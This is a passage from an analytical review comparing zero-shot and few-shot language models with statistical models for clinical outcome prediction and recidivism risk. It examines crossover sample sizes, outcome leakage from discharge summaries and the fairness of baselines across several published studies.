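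For outcomes other than death, these studies show little sign that the gap is narrowing. In REACT-LLM, the newer reasoning models were no better than older models at predicting sepsis, and o3-mini and GPT-4o scored almost the same on long stays (0.671 and 0.662). This may be because general medical knowledge is most useful for predicting death. The sickest patients are the most likely to die in any hospital, and a language model can usually identify them. Whether a patient stays for more than two weeks also depends on the hospital's discharge practices and on whether there is somewhere to send the patient, and even a better general model can't learn these from a list of laboratory values.

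## How many labelled cases does a statistical model need to overtake a language model?

In most tests so far, a statistical model has needed between a few dozen and a few hundred labelled cases to overtake a language model. Most of the statistical models in the previous section were trained on thousands. A zero-shot language model predicts equally well whether a hospital has recorded ten outcomes or ten thousand, because it uses none of them. A statistical model learns only from labelled cases, so it improves as they accumulate. If the language model is ahead at first, the statistical model overtakes it at some training size and is the better choice from then on.

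### Why prior knowledge counts for less as data accumulate

Here is an illustration with invented numbers. Suppose published research puts the death rate for some condition at 10%, and a hospital trusts that figure as much as it would trust 50 patients of its own. This is equivalent to starting with 50 imaginary patients, 5 of whom died. The hospital then treats 20 real patients, and 6 of them die. Its combined estimate is

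$$\frac{5+6}{50+20} = 15.7\%.$$

After 2,000 patients and 600 deaths, the estimate is

$$\frac{5+600}{50+2000} = 29.5\%.$$

The hospital's own patients died at a rate of 30% both times. If the true rate is 15% and the first 20 patients were unlucky, the prior helped a lot by bringing the estimate down from 30% to 15.7%. If the true rate is 30%, the prior made the first estimate 14 percentage points too low. With 2,000 patients, the same prior makes the estimate too low by only half a point.

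A zero-shot language model is like a hospital that keeps its estimated death rate at 10% whatever happens to its patients, while a tabular baseline is like a hospital that ignores the published research. A real model also has to estimate much more than one rate. Logistic regression with 20 fields has to estimate 21 numbers from the same few deaths, so it needs more cases to become useful, and knowing in advance which fields matter helps more.

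### The first learning curves

*TabLLM*, a study of serialization by Hegselmann and colleagues, first circulated in 2022 and led to most later work on this question. Its language model, T0, is very weak by current standards.

With no labelled rows, T0's probabilities for "Yes" and "No" give the prediction. For the few-shot version, Hegselmann and colleagues fine-tuned T0 on a small sample of labelled rows, going through them 30 times and adjusting a small set of weights to make the correct answers more probable. They increased the sample in steps from 4 rows to 512, then used all the training rows. They repeated most of the experiments with five random seeds and tested on a fifth of the data.

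The study used nine public datasets, with between 748 and 48,842 rows. The four in the table are about people, while some of the others are not (one is about cars and another about a board game). The task in these four is to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000, has diabetes, will accept a bank's offer of a deposit account, or is a good credit risk. Each cell gives T0's AUROC, then XGBoost's.

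| Labelled rows | Income | Diabetes | Bank | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.84 / – | 0.68 / – | 0.63 / – | 0.53 / – |
| 4 | 0.84 / 0.50 | 0.61 / 0.50 | 0.59 / 0.50 | 0.69 / 0.50 |
| 16 | 0.84 / 0.77 | 0.69 / 0.72 | 0.65 / 0.68 | 0.66 / 0.59 |
| 64 | 0.84 / 0.82 | 0.73 / 0.73 | 0.69 / 0.83 | 0.70 / 0.67 |
| 256 | 0.87 / 0.87 | 0.78 / 0.80 | 0.87 / 0.88 | 0.72 / 0.73 |
| All | 0.92 / 0.93 | 0.80 / 0.84 | 0.92 / 0.94 | 0.70 / 0.78 |

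Income is the clearest success for the language model. XGBoost needed 128 labelled cases to reach the 0.84 that T0 scored with none. This makes sense because education and occupation are good clues to income, and a model can learn that from ordinary text. T0's training tasks included no medical data, and its predictions of diabetes with no labelled cases were worse.

Hegselmann and colleagues say in their summary that T0 beat or matched the tree models up to 256 examples on seven of the nine datasets. This overstates T0's performance, because on the bank data XGBoost was slightly ahead at 16 examples and far ahead at 64.

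The results for four examples are also less impressive than they look, because XGBoost learned nothing from so few rows. It scored exactly 0.50 on all nine datasets, with no variation between random seeds, which means it gave everybody the same score. This is probably because XGBoost's default settings forbid any split that leaves too little data on one side, and with four rows every split does. Hegselmann and colleagues suggest that XGBoost did poorly with few examples because it overfitted, meaning it learned accidental patterns in the training rows. That may explain its results at 16 or 32 examples, but not at four.

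Logistic regression often did better than the trees. The best baseline was TabPFN, a neural network that its developers trained in advance on synthetic tables so that it would learn patterns common in tables. It matched T0 after 4 to 256 examples, depending on the dataset.

T0 does not always improve steadily as it gets more labelled examples. Its AUROC for diabetes fell from 0.68 with no examples to 0.61 with four, and did not recover until it had 16. On a heart disease dataset, its AUROC rose from 0.54 with no examples to 0.76 with four and 0.87 with 16. Hegselmann and colleagues think the poor start on heart disease may be due to how patients were selected for the dataset, since all of them were eligible for a heart procedure. What T0 had learned about heart disease in general may not have applied to that group. If so, T0 started with a wrong prior, and a few labelled examples were enough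 to reduce its effect.

### The same test on insurance claims

The public datasets are small and tidy, so Hegselmann and colleagues also used the records of a US health insurer. They predicted death among patients over 70, the need for surgery, and hospitalization. The language model did best at predicting death.

| Labelled patients | T0 | Logistic regression | LightGBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | – | – |
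| 16 | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| 64 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| 256 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| 1,024 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| 16,384 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.83 |

Logistic regression overtook T0 between 64 and 256 patients, and LightGBM did so between 256 and 1,024. A study that used only boosted trees like LightGBM would have placed the crossover at several times as many patients. For surgery and hospitalization, T0 led logistic regression by just 0.01 at 16 patients and trailed it at 64.

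T0 also improved more slowly than the baselines once there were hundreds of labelled cases. Hegselmann and colleagues suggest this is because they had to shorten each patient's history to fit T0's input limit. Current models accept far longer inputs, so the histories would no longer need shortening.

The number of labelled patients a statistical model needs to overtake a language model depends partly on how many of them have the outcome. In a further test with unbalanced classes, T0 stayed ahead of logistic regression up to 64 patients on all three tasks. If 5% of patients die, a random sample of 64 includes about three deaths, which is too few for a statistical model to learn much about who dies. For a rare outcome, a hospital may therefore need thousands of patients before the statistical model overtakes the language model.

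Hegselmann and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to T0's predictions of death, made with no labelled patients, to find which features influenced them. The five features that raised predicted risk most, including atrial fibrillation and being male, were all associated with significantly more deaths in the data. Of the five that lowered it most, only being female was associated with significantly fewer. T0's predictions seem to have captured what makes death more likely better than what makes it less likely, and labelled cases can correct that sort of weakness.

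### Ten patients in Boston and Wuhan

Zhu and colleagues, whose hospital benchmark the previous section described, also trained their conventional models on ten patients, five with the outcome and five without. They compared these models with language models from 2024 and 2025. The table shows results for MIMIC-IV. ConCare, like AdaCare, is a neural network designed for hospital records.

| Model | Death, AUROC | Death, AUPRC | Readmission, AUROC | Readmission, AUPRC |
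|---|---|---|---|---|
| CatBoost, ten patients | 0.622 | 0.195 | 0.523 | 0.270 |
| ConCare, ten patients | 0.726 | 0.307 | 0.703 | 0.487 |
| AdaCare, ten patients | 0.800 | 0.549 | 0.644 | 0.425 |
| GPT-4o | 0.860 | 0.422 | 0.627 | 0.344 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.840 | 0.421 | 0.739 | 0.436 |

On AUROC, GPT-4o beats every ten-patient baseline at predicting death, and DeepSeek-R1 beats every one at predicting readmission. Zhu and colleagues take this as evidence that language models are valuable when data are scarce. The best baselines here are neural networks, so the result does not depend on the suspiciously weak tree models. (A single decision tree actually did worse at predicting death with 8,750 patients than with ten, which is another sign that something was wrong with the trees.)

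But the evidence is weak. The order reverses on AUPRC, where a network trained on ten patients beats both language models on each task. The AUROC leads are 0.06 and 0.04, about the size of the standard deviations, which are large because the test set has only 200 patients. GPT-4o's lead also depends on the worked example in its prompt. Zhu and colleagues found that without the example, GPT-4o scores below AdaCare (0.762 against 0.800).

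The benchmark included no training sizes between ten and 8,750 cases, so it can't show where statistical models overtake GPT-4o. The fully trained recurrent networks were well ahead of GPT-4o, so the crossover lies somewhere in that range.

On the Covid-19 patients from Wuhan, two statistical models beat the best language model after training on only ten patients. CatBoost predicted death with an AUROC of 0.994 and a random forest with 0.992, while GPT-4o, the best language model in the 2025 version of the paper, reached 0.968. If one or two blood tests nearly separate the patients who died from the rest, ten patients may be enough to identify those tests, and prior knowledge adds little. XGBoost reached only 0.627 from ten patients, so even on this easy task, a study with XGBoost as its only baseline would have reported a large win for the language model.

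### Small clinical datasets

Bigan and Dufour (2026) ran the most direct recent test. They compared GPT-4o (the August 2024 version) and Llama 3.3 70B with logistic regression, random forests, LightGBM, and two networks pretrained on synthetic tables, TabPFN and TabICL. The training sets had 10, 20 or 50 patients. They chose datasets published after the language models' training data ended, to make sure the models had not seen them.

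One dataset records whether patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, died within 30 days. The other two test the same skills, but on diagnosis rather than forecasting. One records whether a patient's stomach cancer had spread to the lymph nodes, and the other records which of two types of acute leukemia a patient had.

Bigan and Dufour put all the training patients' data in the prompt, each case followed by the correct answer, and did no fine-tuning. They then added the new patient and asked for a one-word answer such as "survives" or "dies". They calculated the risk from the probability the model assigned to that word. For each training size, they repeated this with nine separate sets of training patients and tested every model on 400 other patients.

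With ten training patients, both language models had a significantly higher average AUROC than every baseline on all three datasets. With 20, this was still true for sepsis and stomach cancer but not for leukemia. With 50, they no longer led consistently. The language models did about as well with ten patients as the baselines did with 50, with AUROCs between 0.78 and 0.94.

The language models' results also depended much less on which patients were in the training set. The standard deviation across the nine sets was roughly 2 to 15 times smaller than for the baselines. A hospital with ten patients has only one set of ten, and an unlucky set could make a tabular model's predictions useless. This sensitivity is another reason to be careful with the ten-patient results from MIMIC-IV, where the reported uncertainty comes only from resampling the test patients. AdaCare might have scored much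 higher or lower if it had been trained on a different ten.

Bigan and Dufour then removed everything from the prompt that indicated what the numbers meant. They renamed age and creatinine C14 and C1, standardized the values, coded the outcomes as 0 and 1, and left out any mention of patients. The language models' AUROC dropped to about the level of the baselines. So their advantage came from prior knowledge of sepsis or cancer, and they were no better than ordinary statistical methods at finding patterns in ten rows of numbers without context.

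Removing only the units made no difference. Giving each field the name of the next one lowered the AUROC for sepsis and leukemia, but it stayed above the baselines. The stomach cancer predictions hardly changed, probably because a value such as "T2" is recognizable as a tumour stage whatever the field is called.

The language models did well, but the baselines had almost nothing to learn from. The training sets kept each dataset's outcome rate, so a set of ten sepsis patients could include only one death, and no method can learn from one death how 20 fields relate to dying. The language models' raw probabilities were also poor. Most were close to 0 or 1, and they needed recalibration before their Brier scores were comparable to those of the best baselines. Bigan and Dufour own shares in TinyPred, which develops predictive models, so an independent replication would be useful.

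Labelled examples sometimes help a language model even when the statistical baseline has plenty of data. In the study of return visits by Liu and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model, had an AUROC of 0.703 at Weill Cornell with no examples, 0.733 with one from each class and 0.746 with three from each. CatBoost scored 0.723, so Gemini overtook it with one example from each class. Gemini had doctors' notes as well as coded fields, which complicates the comparison. At Vanderbilt, extra examples did not reliably help GPT-5 mini.

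Embeddings can make use of a small number of labels with less computation. In *Language Model Representations for Efficient Few-Shot Tabular Classification*, Kang, Ram and colleagues (2026) computed an embedding for each row and classified new rows by a weighted vote of the labelled ones, giving more weight to rows whose embeddings pointed in a similar direction. After two simple corrections, the method was competitive with specialized tabular models with up to 32 labelled rows. The tests used tables rich in text, not clinical records.

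### Who has so few labelled cases?

Large hospitals usually have plenty of labelled cases for common outcomes, because their records show who died or was readmitted. A hospital that discharges hundreds of patients a week would collect enough cases to pass most of the crossovers above within a few months, unless the outcome was very rare. Language models have improved a lot since T0, so the crossover should now come later, but probably not as late as tens of thousands of cases. In Kuo's study of bleeding in the brain, XGBoost trained on 1,016 patients outperformed GPT-5.3 Instant, a 2026 model.

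Rare diseases are a stronger argument for using language models. Hegselmann and colleagues mention 10,000 of them, each affecting very few patients, and a hospital may never collect a hundred cases of some of them. But language models learn from text, and there may be little text about a disease that few doctors have seen.

This problem is worse for new diseases, which Zhu and colleagues give as an example of where language models could be useful. The Wuhan patients had a new disease, and ten of them were enough for CatBoost to beat every language model in the 2025 comparison. Those language models also had the advantage of training data that included years of Covid-19 research, which did not exist in January 2020. At the start of an outbreak, a language model would have to rely on training data about similar infections.

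Early clinical trials are the third common suggestion. Bigan and Dufour note that phase II drug trials typically have fewer than 50 patients, and they propose using those patients to predict the results of a larger phase III trial before it starts. Their experiments don't show that this would work, because none of the datasets included treatment as a variable. If a model made different errors for treated and untreated patients, the drug could look more effective than it is.

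Anyone with only 20 labelled patients also has trouble finding out whether a model works. Bigan and Dufour could test on 400 patients because their datasets were larger than that. They concede that with 20 patients in total, it would be nearly impossible to set any aside for testing. They suggest, among other things, sharing the model with other hospitals, which could test it on their own patients.

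A hospital in this position could also use a published risk score, which these experiments left out, and adjust it to local outcomes as they arrive. The score's weights come from thousands of patients elsewhere, so it contains prior knowledge too, and it takes little compute to run and is easy to inspect. The baselines trained from scratch on ten patients had no medical knowledge, so beating them does not show that a language model would beat a published score.

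## Do language models win when they can read clinical notes?

Clinical notes usually improve a language model's predictions, and several studies report that a language model with notes beat a statistical model. Most of these results are weaker evidence than they look, because in some the notes were written after the outcome, and in others the statistical model came from another hospital or wasn't given the notes. In fairer comparisons, the language model's lead is small or disappears.

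We can reasonably expect notes to help, because a doctor may write down facts that a coded record often has no field for, such as that a patient lives alone, has stopped eating or refuses dialysis. Meehl's broken-leg argument is about facts of this kind. Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models in Critical Care Medicine*, a review of 41 papers, list the handling of free text as an advantage of language models, since nobody has to turn the text into variables by hand.

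### High scores from discharge summaries

The highest scores come from the hospital benchmark by Zhu and colleagues. For the 2025 version, they gave language models the discharge summaries of 200 MIMIC-IV patients, 17 of whom had died in hospital. They asked the models for the probability of death or of readmission within 30 days, without showing them any labelled cases. For comparison, they fine-tuned five BERT models on the summaries of 8,750 other patients. The best of the five was GatorTron, which its developers had already trained on hospital notes.

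| Model | Death, AUROC | Death, AUPRC | Readmission, AUROC | Readmission, AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GatorTron, fine-tuned | 0.915 | 0.714 | 0.760 | 0.590 |
| GPT-4o | 0.940 | 0.580 | 0.759 | 0.664 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.966 | 0.690 | 0.852 | 0.715 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.971 | 0.652 | 0.873 | 0.785 |
| o3-mini-high | 0.975 | 0.717 | 0.876 | 0.755 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.976 | 0.696 | 0.582 | 0.563 |

Zhu and colleagues conclude that the leading language models now "decisively outperform" fine-tuned BERT models. DeepSeek-V3 and o3-mini-high do clearly lead in predicting readmission, on both AUROC and AUPRC. In predicting death, DeepSeek-R1 is ahead of GatorTron by 0.06 on AUROC but slightly behind on AUPRC, and neither difference is very certain because there were only 17 deaths.

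The BERT models also received much less of each summary. Zhu and colleagues cut the input to 512 tokens for every model they fine-tuned, including one designed to take 4,096, but allowed 8,192 tokens for the models they prompted. Discharge summaries of patients with kidney failure averaged about 1,600 tokens in Yang's *Enhance the after-discharge mortality rate prediction via learning from the medical notes* (2026), which used the older MIMIC-III data. Software normally shortens long texts by cutting the end. If that happened here, the BERT models' input left out the end of most summaries, where doctors describe how the stay turned out.

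No tabular model received the summaries in any form, so these results can't show whether language models use notes better than statistical models do. The closest comparison is with AdaCare, which used the daily measurements of what appear to be the same patients. Its AUROC for death was lower than DeepSeek-R1's (0.943 against 0.976), but its AUPRC of 0.82 was higher than any language model's in the table.

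### What a discharge summary gives away

Here is an invented discharge summary that contains neither "died" nor "expired":

> Admitted with pneumonia and septic shock. Kidneys failed on day 3 and dialysis did not help. On day 6, after a meeting with the family, the team withdrew the ventilator and began comfort care. Belongings returned to the patient's daughter.

Comfort care relieves pain and distress without trying to prolong life, so anyone who reads to the end of the summary can tell what happened. A doctor who wants a prediction on day 1 has only the first sentence. A model that scores well on the whole summary may be unable to predict the outcome from that sentence, and deleting a few obvious words from the summary would not fix this.

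The appendix to the 2025 version confirms that all the notes were discharge summaries. The cleaning steps removed punctuation, capital letters and the marks left by de-identification, but no words about death. (Zhu and colleagues removed some of those words for the 2026 version.) The prompt even showed the models how to use this kind of clue. Its sample answer gives a risk of 0.90 for a patient who leaves intensive care for a palliative ward.

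The results for Gemma 3 4B, a small model from March 2025, suggest that the clues mattered a lot. Given daily measurements such as blood pressure and consciousness scores, it could barely pick out the patients who would die, with an AUROC of at most 0.635. Given the discharge summaries, its AUROC was 0.966, higher than GPT-4o's. It is more likely that the summaries revealed who died than that the model became an excellent forecaster when it received text.

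This mistake is easy to make in a retrospective study because the whole record already exists when the researcher assembles the inputs. Most of the papers that Shi and colleagues reviewed were retrospective. Coded data can leak too. Şakiroğlu and Çolak (2026), in *Dynamic Prediction of Emergency Department Admissions Using Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, give the example of laboratory results that arrive later in an emergency visit, which they exclude by setting time zero at the patient's arrival.

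Readmission should be a fairer test, since doctors write the summary at about the time the question arises. But the definition of the outcome is unclear, because the prompt again counts a death within 30 days as a readmission, while the table of patient numbers in the appendix describes readmission to intensive care. The table lists 53 of the 200 test patients as readmitted and the other 147 as not, so the 17 who died in hospital must be in one group or the other.

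If they are among the 53, perhaps because the record gives their date of death as their discharge date, this could explain DeepSeek-R1's strange score of 0.582. The same model reached 0.739 from measurements alone. Suppose it recognized from the summaries that these 17 patients were dead and concluded that they could not be readmitted. It would then have put them at the bottom of its ranking. If it ranked the other 36 as well as DeepSeek-V3 ranked the whole group, its AUROC would be

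$$\frac{36}{53}\times 0.87 \approx 0.59.$$

That is very close to the reported figure, but the match could be a coincidence, and a fault in how the software extracted the answers might also produce a low score. If the explanation is right, the other models' readmission scores overstate their ability to forecast, because about a third of the "readmitted" patients had died and their summaries already said so.

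The 0.976 for death therefore shows that DeepSeek-R1 can usually tell from a finished summary whether the patient died, with no training on local cases. This could help a hospital fill in missing outcomes in old records. But that result is not evidence that the model can predict a death before it happens. The 0.908 from first-day notes in the 2026 version gives a better idea of how well it can do that.

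Ravichandran, Osmandoja and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Unified Multimodal Learners for Clinical Prediction*, also restricted the inputs by time, using data from the first 48 hours in intensive care to predict death in hospital for MIMIC-III patients. They fine-tuned several language models with up to about 9 billion parameters. The AUROCs were 0.85 to 0.88 from notes alone, 0.86 to 0.89 from 13 vital signs and other measurements alone, and 0.91 to 0.93 from both together. Adding notes to the measurements improved the predictions, but no model came near an AUROC of 0.976.

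Their baseline combined an older BERT model for the notes with an LSTM for the measurements. It had the same information and training patients as the language models, and reached 0.90. The language models beat it by 0.01 to 0.03 in a fair comparison, though without published confidence intervals it is hard to know how reliable that lead is. Getting this lead doesn't require a large model, since ModernBERT, a recent BERT model that can read 8,192 tokens, tied with the best language models at 0.93. This makes it more likely that the BERT models in Zhu and colleagues' study did worse partly because they read so little of each summary.

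### Beating a model from somewhere else

Shmilovitch, Katson and colleagues (2025), in *GPT-4 as a Clinical Decision Support Tool in Ischemic Stroke Management*, largely avoided the timing problem by using records from patients' arrival at the emergency department. They studied 100 consecutive patients with ischemic stroke (a stroke caused by a blocked artery) at a hospital in Haifa. They translated the records, including the written results of brain scans, from Hebrew and gave them to a November 2023 version of GPT-4. They asked the model five times for each patient's chance of dying within 90 days and averaged the answers.

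Thirteen patients died, ten of them among the 25 that GPT-4 rated at highest risk. GPT-4 had an AUROC of 0.89 (95% interval 0.81 to 0.98). Two published models, PRACTICE and PREMISE, had lower AUROCs on the same patients, at 0.70 and 0.77. The difference between GPT-4 and PREMISE was not statistically significant (P = 0.07). The P values come from a log-rank test, which compares survival curves and is not the usual test for comparing two AUROCs.

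Neither published model was fitted to patients in Haifa, and both were built for slightly different problems. PRACTICE was fitted to patients who had a thrombectomy, a procedure to pull the clot out of the artery, but only 42 of the 100 patients in Haifa had one. PREMISE was designed to predict early death after a stroke, while the outcome here was death within 90 days.

Such a mismatch can damage a model's ranking of patients as well as its probabilities. Doctors perform thrombectomies mostly on patients with a blockage in a large artery. A model fitted only to those patients can learn very little about how much a large blockage raises the risk, because nearly all of them have one. In Haifa, 55 patients had a large blockage and 45 did not, so whether a patient had one could be among the most useful facts in the record, and a locally trained model could weight it suitably. Adjusting PRACTICE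 to the local death rate would not improve its ranking, because the patients would stay in the same order.

The study can help a hospital choose between GPT-4 and one of these two scores, but it doesn't show that GPT-4 would beat a model trained in Haifa, and 13 deaths are too few to train a good one. The closest evidence is Kuo's study of bleeding in the brain, another kind of stroke, in which locally trained XGBoost beat a much newer GPT model.

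It is also unclear how much GPT-4 gained from the text. When Shmilovitch and colleagues removed the narrative description of each case, the model's treatment advice agreed less well with what doctors had done (AUROC fell from 0.80 to 0.70). They do not report the same test for its predictions of death. Those predictions were also far too high. GPT-4 estimated an average risk of 55% for patients who died and 32% for patients who survived, or about 35% overall, but 13% of the patients died.

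### Death after surgery

Chen, Ruan and Chen (2025), in *Predicting 30-Day Postoperative Mortality and American Society of Anesthesiologists Physical Status*, trained their baselines locally. They used records of 24,491 surgical patients from a hospital in Taiwan and tested every model on 4,899 of them, 96 of whom died in hospital within 30 days of their operation. They trained XGBoost on coded fields such as age, laboratory values and vital signs, and gave the language model, Llama 3.1 8B (2024), mainly free text, including the diagnosis, the history of the present illness and earlier discharge summaries.

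Chen, Ruan and Chen also gave Llama nine labelled examples and relevant passages from an anaesthesia textbook. To find the passages, the software split the textbook into short pieces, computed an embedding for each, and added to the prompt the eight whose embeddings were closest to that of the patient's record. They then removed the examples and the passages in turn. The numbers of patients below are calculated from the precision, recall and specificity they report.

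| Model | Patients flagged | Deaths among them | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama with textbook and examples | 290 | 90 | 0.466 |
| Llama with textbook only | 478 | 68 | 0.237 |
| Llama with examples only | 1,816 | 84 | 0.088 |
| Llama with neither | 2,387 | 54 | 0.044 |
| XGBoost, randomized search | 61 | 35 | 0.446 |
| XGBoost, grid search | 432 | 79 | 0.299 |

Without the textbook or examples, Llama was close to guessing. It flagged about half of all patients and caught just over half of the deaths. Its F1 of 0.044 was barely above the 0.038 it would get by flagging everyone. Adding either the textbook or the examples improved its predictions, and adding both improved them far more. Such a large benefit from general passages about anaesthesia is surprising, and the paper has no test with irrelevant passages to show whether their content was responsible.

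Llama's narrow win over XGBoost is not convincing. F1 depends on the cut-off, and the two models used very different ones. Llama flagged nearly five times as many patients as the better XGBoost model and caught many more of the deaths, but it raised 200 false alarms instead of 26. The two XGBoost models differ only in how the software searched for settings, yet their F1 scores are 0.15 apart, much more than the 0.02 between Llama and the better one.

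Chen, Ruan and Chen describe Llama's AUROC of 0.957 as comparable to XGBoost's, which suggests the models ranked patients about equally well. They also report a significantly higher AUPRC for Llama, which is better evidence for the language model than the F1 score. However, their intervals are hard to trust, because the one for Llama's F1 runs only from 0.4654 to 0.4672, while chance alone could move a precision of 90 out of 290 by about 0.05 in either direction.

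The timing of the notes is uncertain too. Chen, Ruan and Chen write that they used the discharge summary from before the operation and up to four earlier ones. But they also excluded 93,688 cases in which the surgery came after all of the patient's discharge dates. As written, this rule keeps patients who have a discharge after the operation, whether or not they also have one before it. This may be a wording error. But if any of the summaries came from the stay that included the operation, they could describe its complications, and Llama would have had information that XGBoost did not.

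### The same model with and without the notes

Researchers can test whether notes help by running the same model on the coded fields alone, the notes alone, and both together. Ravichandran and colleagues did this in a July 2026 paper, using records of 1,516 patients at a German transplant centre to predict whether a transplanted kidney would fail within 360 days of an outpatient visit. They trained on earlier records and tested on the latest 20%, as a hospital would have to in practice. The baseline was a gradient-boosted tree model that the centre is already evaluating in a clinical study.

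| Model | Fields only, AUROC | Notes only, AUROC | Both, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-boosted trees | 0.89 | – | – |
| ModernBERT | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Qwen 8B | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Qwen3 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| Gemma 2 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.89 |

Given only the coded fields, every text model did slightly worse than the trees, even after fine-tuning, which fits the earlier results on structured records. Adding the notes raised each text model's score by 0.01 to 0.04, enough to tie with the trees or lead by 0.01. On AUPRC, the trees scored 0.43 and most models given both inputs scored between 0.45 and 0.47, though Gemma 2 scored 0.40. Ravichandran and colleagues write that their approach outperforms the tree model, but the lead is very small, and they publish neither confidence intervals nor the number of transplants that failed.

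The notes contain information that the coded fields lack. In the paper's sample prompt, the doctor's note records that a patient had stopped taking an antiviral drug on his own while the virus was still active, and the coded part of the prompt doesn't include this. It is close to a real broken-leg fact, but it also shows how hard such facts are to weigh, because the patient's kidney did not fail within the year.

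The trees never received the notes, so the first row of the table has missing entries. This leaves open the main question, which is whether the notes would have helped the trees as much as they helped the language models.

### Giving notes to a statistical model

A statistical model can use notes if somebody converts them into columns, most simply by counting words. In a May 2026 paper, Yang predicted which patients with kidney failure would die within a set period after leaving hospital. The columns were counts of the 400 most frequent words in the notes of 6,365 patients from MIMIC-III. Yang excluded patients who had died in hospital, which removes the most obvious way for the notes to reveal the outcome. Yang did not test a prompted language model.

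A random forest given eight basic facts about each admission predicted death within 30 days with an AUROC of 0.59. Adding the word counts raised it to 0.68. A small neural network that learned how much weight to give each type of note did better than the tree models at every period from 15 days to a year. So a statistical model can gain as much from notes as the language models in the transplant study did, even when it ignores word order.

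The gain is large partly because the starting point was poor. The eight facts were things like age, insurance, religion and marital status, with no laboratory values or vital signs. An ordinary coded record would also provide some of what the notes added.

The most important column for XGBoost was the word "hospice", followed by age and then "dnr" (do not resuscitate). Among patients whose notes contained "hospice", 37% survived for 30 days and 10% for a year. Using the word isn't leakage if it was in the notes at discharge. But staff who arrange hospice care already expect the patient to die soon, so a model that relies on the word mostly repeats their judgment. A language model given the same notes can do this too, and its AUROC wouldn't measure how much of its accuracy came from the judgment of the doctors who wrote them.

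### Adding the statistical model's prediction to the prompt

An older study, *Evaluating the accuracy of a state-of-the-art large language model* (2024), used records from seven New York hospitals to predict which emergency patients would be admitted. The researchers trained XGBoost on the coded data and Bio-Clinical-BERT on the text, and combined the two. They tested GPT-4 alone, with similar past cases added to the prompt, and with both past cases and the trained models' predicted probability of admission.

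| Model | AUROC | AUPRC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 0.79 | 0.48 | 77.5% |
| GPT-4 with past cases | 0.82 | 0.56 | 81.3% |
| GPT-4 with past cases and the probability | 0.87 | 0.71 | 83.1% |
| XGBoost and BERT combined | 0.88 | 0.72 | 82.9% |

GPT-4 alone did much worse than the statistical model, and adding past cases closed only part of the gap. Adding the statistical model's probability closed nearly all of it, but the combination still did not beat the statistical model on AUROC or AUPRC. The combination was more accurate by 0.2 percentage points, which is too little to count as a win.

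GPT-4 could have matched the statistical model's AUROC of 0.88 by copying the probability from the prompt. To do better, it needed to identify the patients whose risk the statistical model had misjudged and correct those estimates without making the others worse. On balance, its adjustments did not help. The BERT model had already used the text, so GPT-4 had less to add than if the statistical model had used only coded fields. GPT-4 is also several generations old, and a current model might make better corrections.

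## Do language models predict reoffending better than risk instruments?

Language models given a short criminal record have predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS, a commercial risk score, or slightly worse. The best evidence that a language model can do better comes from a study of parole hearings, in which GPT-5 was given the transcripts and outperformed a statistical model trained on about 4,000 past cases. However, the study covered only 113 hearings, and the two models had different information.

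Parole was one of the first areas where researchers compared a formula with expert judgment. As *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (2025) recounts, a 1928 report by Burgess compared his statistical predictions with those of two prison psychiatrists. His method did better than one psychiatrist at predicting who would violate parole, and better than the other at predicting who would succeed. Today's instruments are still fairly simple. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, finds that advanced machine learning seems to be rare in real crime risk assessment. It is therefore easier for a language model to beat an existing instrument than to beat a well-trained statistical model.

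### Four language models and 1,000 defendants

COMPAS gives each person a score from 1 to 10, where 1 to 4 means low risk. Much of what researchers know about it comes from Broward County, Florida. In 2016, journalists at ProPublica published the scores and criminal histories of 7,214 people awaiting trial there, along with whether police arrested them again within two years. Dressel and Farid later had 20 online workers predict whether each of 1,000 randomly chosen defendants from this group would reoffend. The workers' majority vote was right slightly more often than COMPAS.

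Early language models did no better on these data. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) found that larger models were more accurate than smaller ones, but their errors and racial biases were similar to or worse than those of COMPAS.

Tan, Mallari and colleagues (2024), in *How Aligned are Generative Models to Humans in High-Stakes Decision-Making?*, tested four newer models on Dressel and Farid's 1,000 defendants. The models read the same short description that the workers had read, giving the defendant's sex, age, current charge, number of earlier convictions and juvenile record. They then answered yes or no to whether the person would commit another crime within two years. Tan and colleagues ran everything with and without the defendant's race. These are the results without it, counting a COMPAS score of 5 or more as a yes:

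| Predictor | Accuracy | Share of yes answers | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 65.2% | 46% | 32% | 38% |
| Majority of 20 workers | 67.0% | 48% | 32% | 34% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 64.0% | 51% | 38% | 34% |
| GPT-4o | 63.0% | 60% | 47% | 26% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 63.5% | 60% | 46% | 26% |
| Mistral NeMo | 62.2% | 62% | 50% | 24% |

The false positive rate is the share of people with no new arrest for whom the model predicted one. The false negative rate is the share of people with a new arrest for whom the model predicted none. Predicting no new arrest for everyone would have been right 52.4% of the time, so none of these predictors is very accurate.

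All four language models did slightly worse than COMPAS, but the differences could be due to chance. The workers' lead over the language models is less likely to be chance. GPT-4o and the workers' majority disagreed on about 145 defendants, and the majority was right on about 92 of them. However, the comparison favours the workers, because each language model gave only one answer and a majority of 20 votes tends to be more accurate than a single vote.

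The language models agreed with the workers on 82% to 89% of defendants but with COMPAS on only about 65%. Tan and colleagues describe this as closer alignment with humans. A simpler explanation is that the workers and the language models had the same few facts, while COMPAS also uses other information, such as a person's education.

Because the answers were yes or no, these results include no AUROC, and the accuracies depend on each model's tendency to answer yes. The study also has no baseline trained on Broward County outcomes, so it compares the language models only with an instrument developed elsewhere. The data have been public since 2016 and could be in the language models' training text, which may have given them an unfair advantage. A later section discusses this problem.

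### Can a language model beat COMPAS by reading its score?

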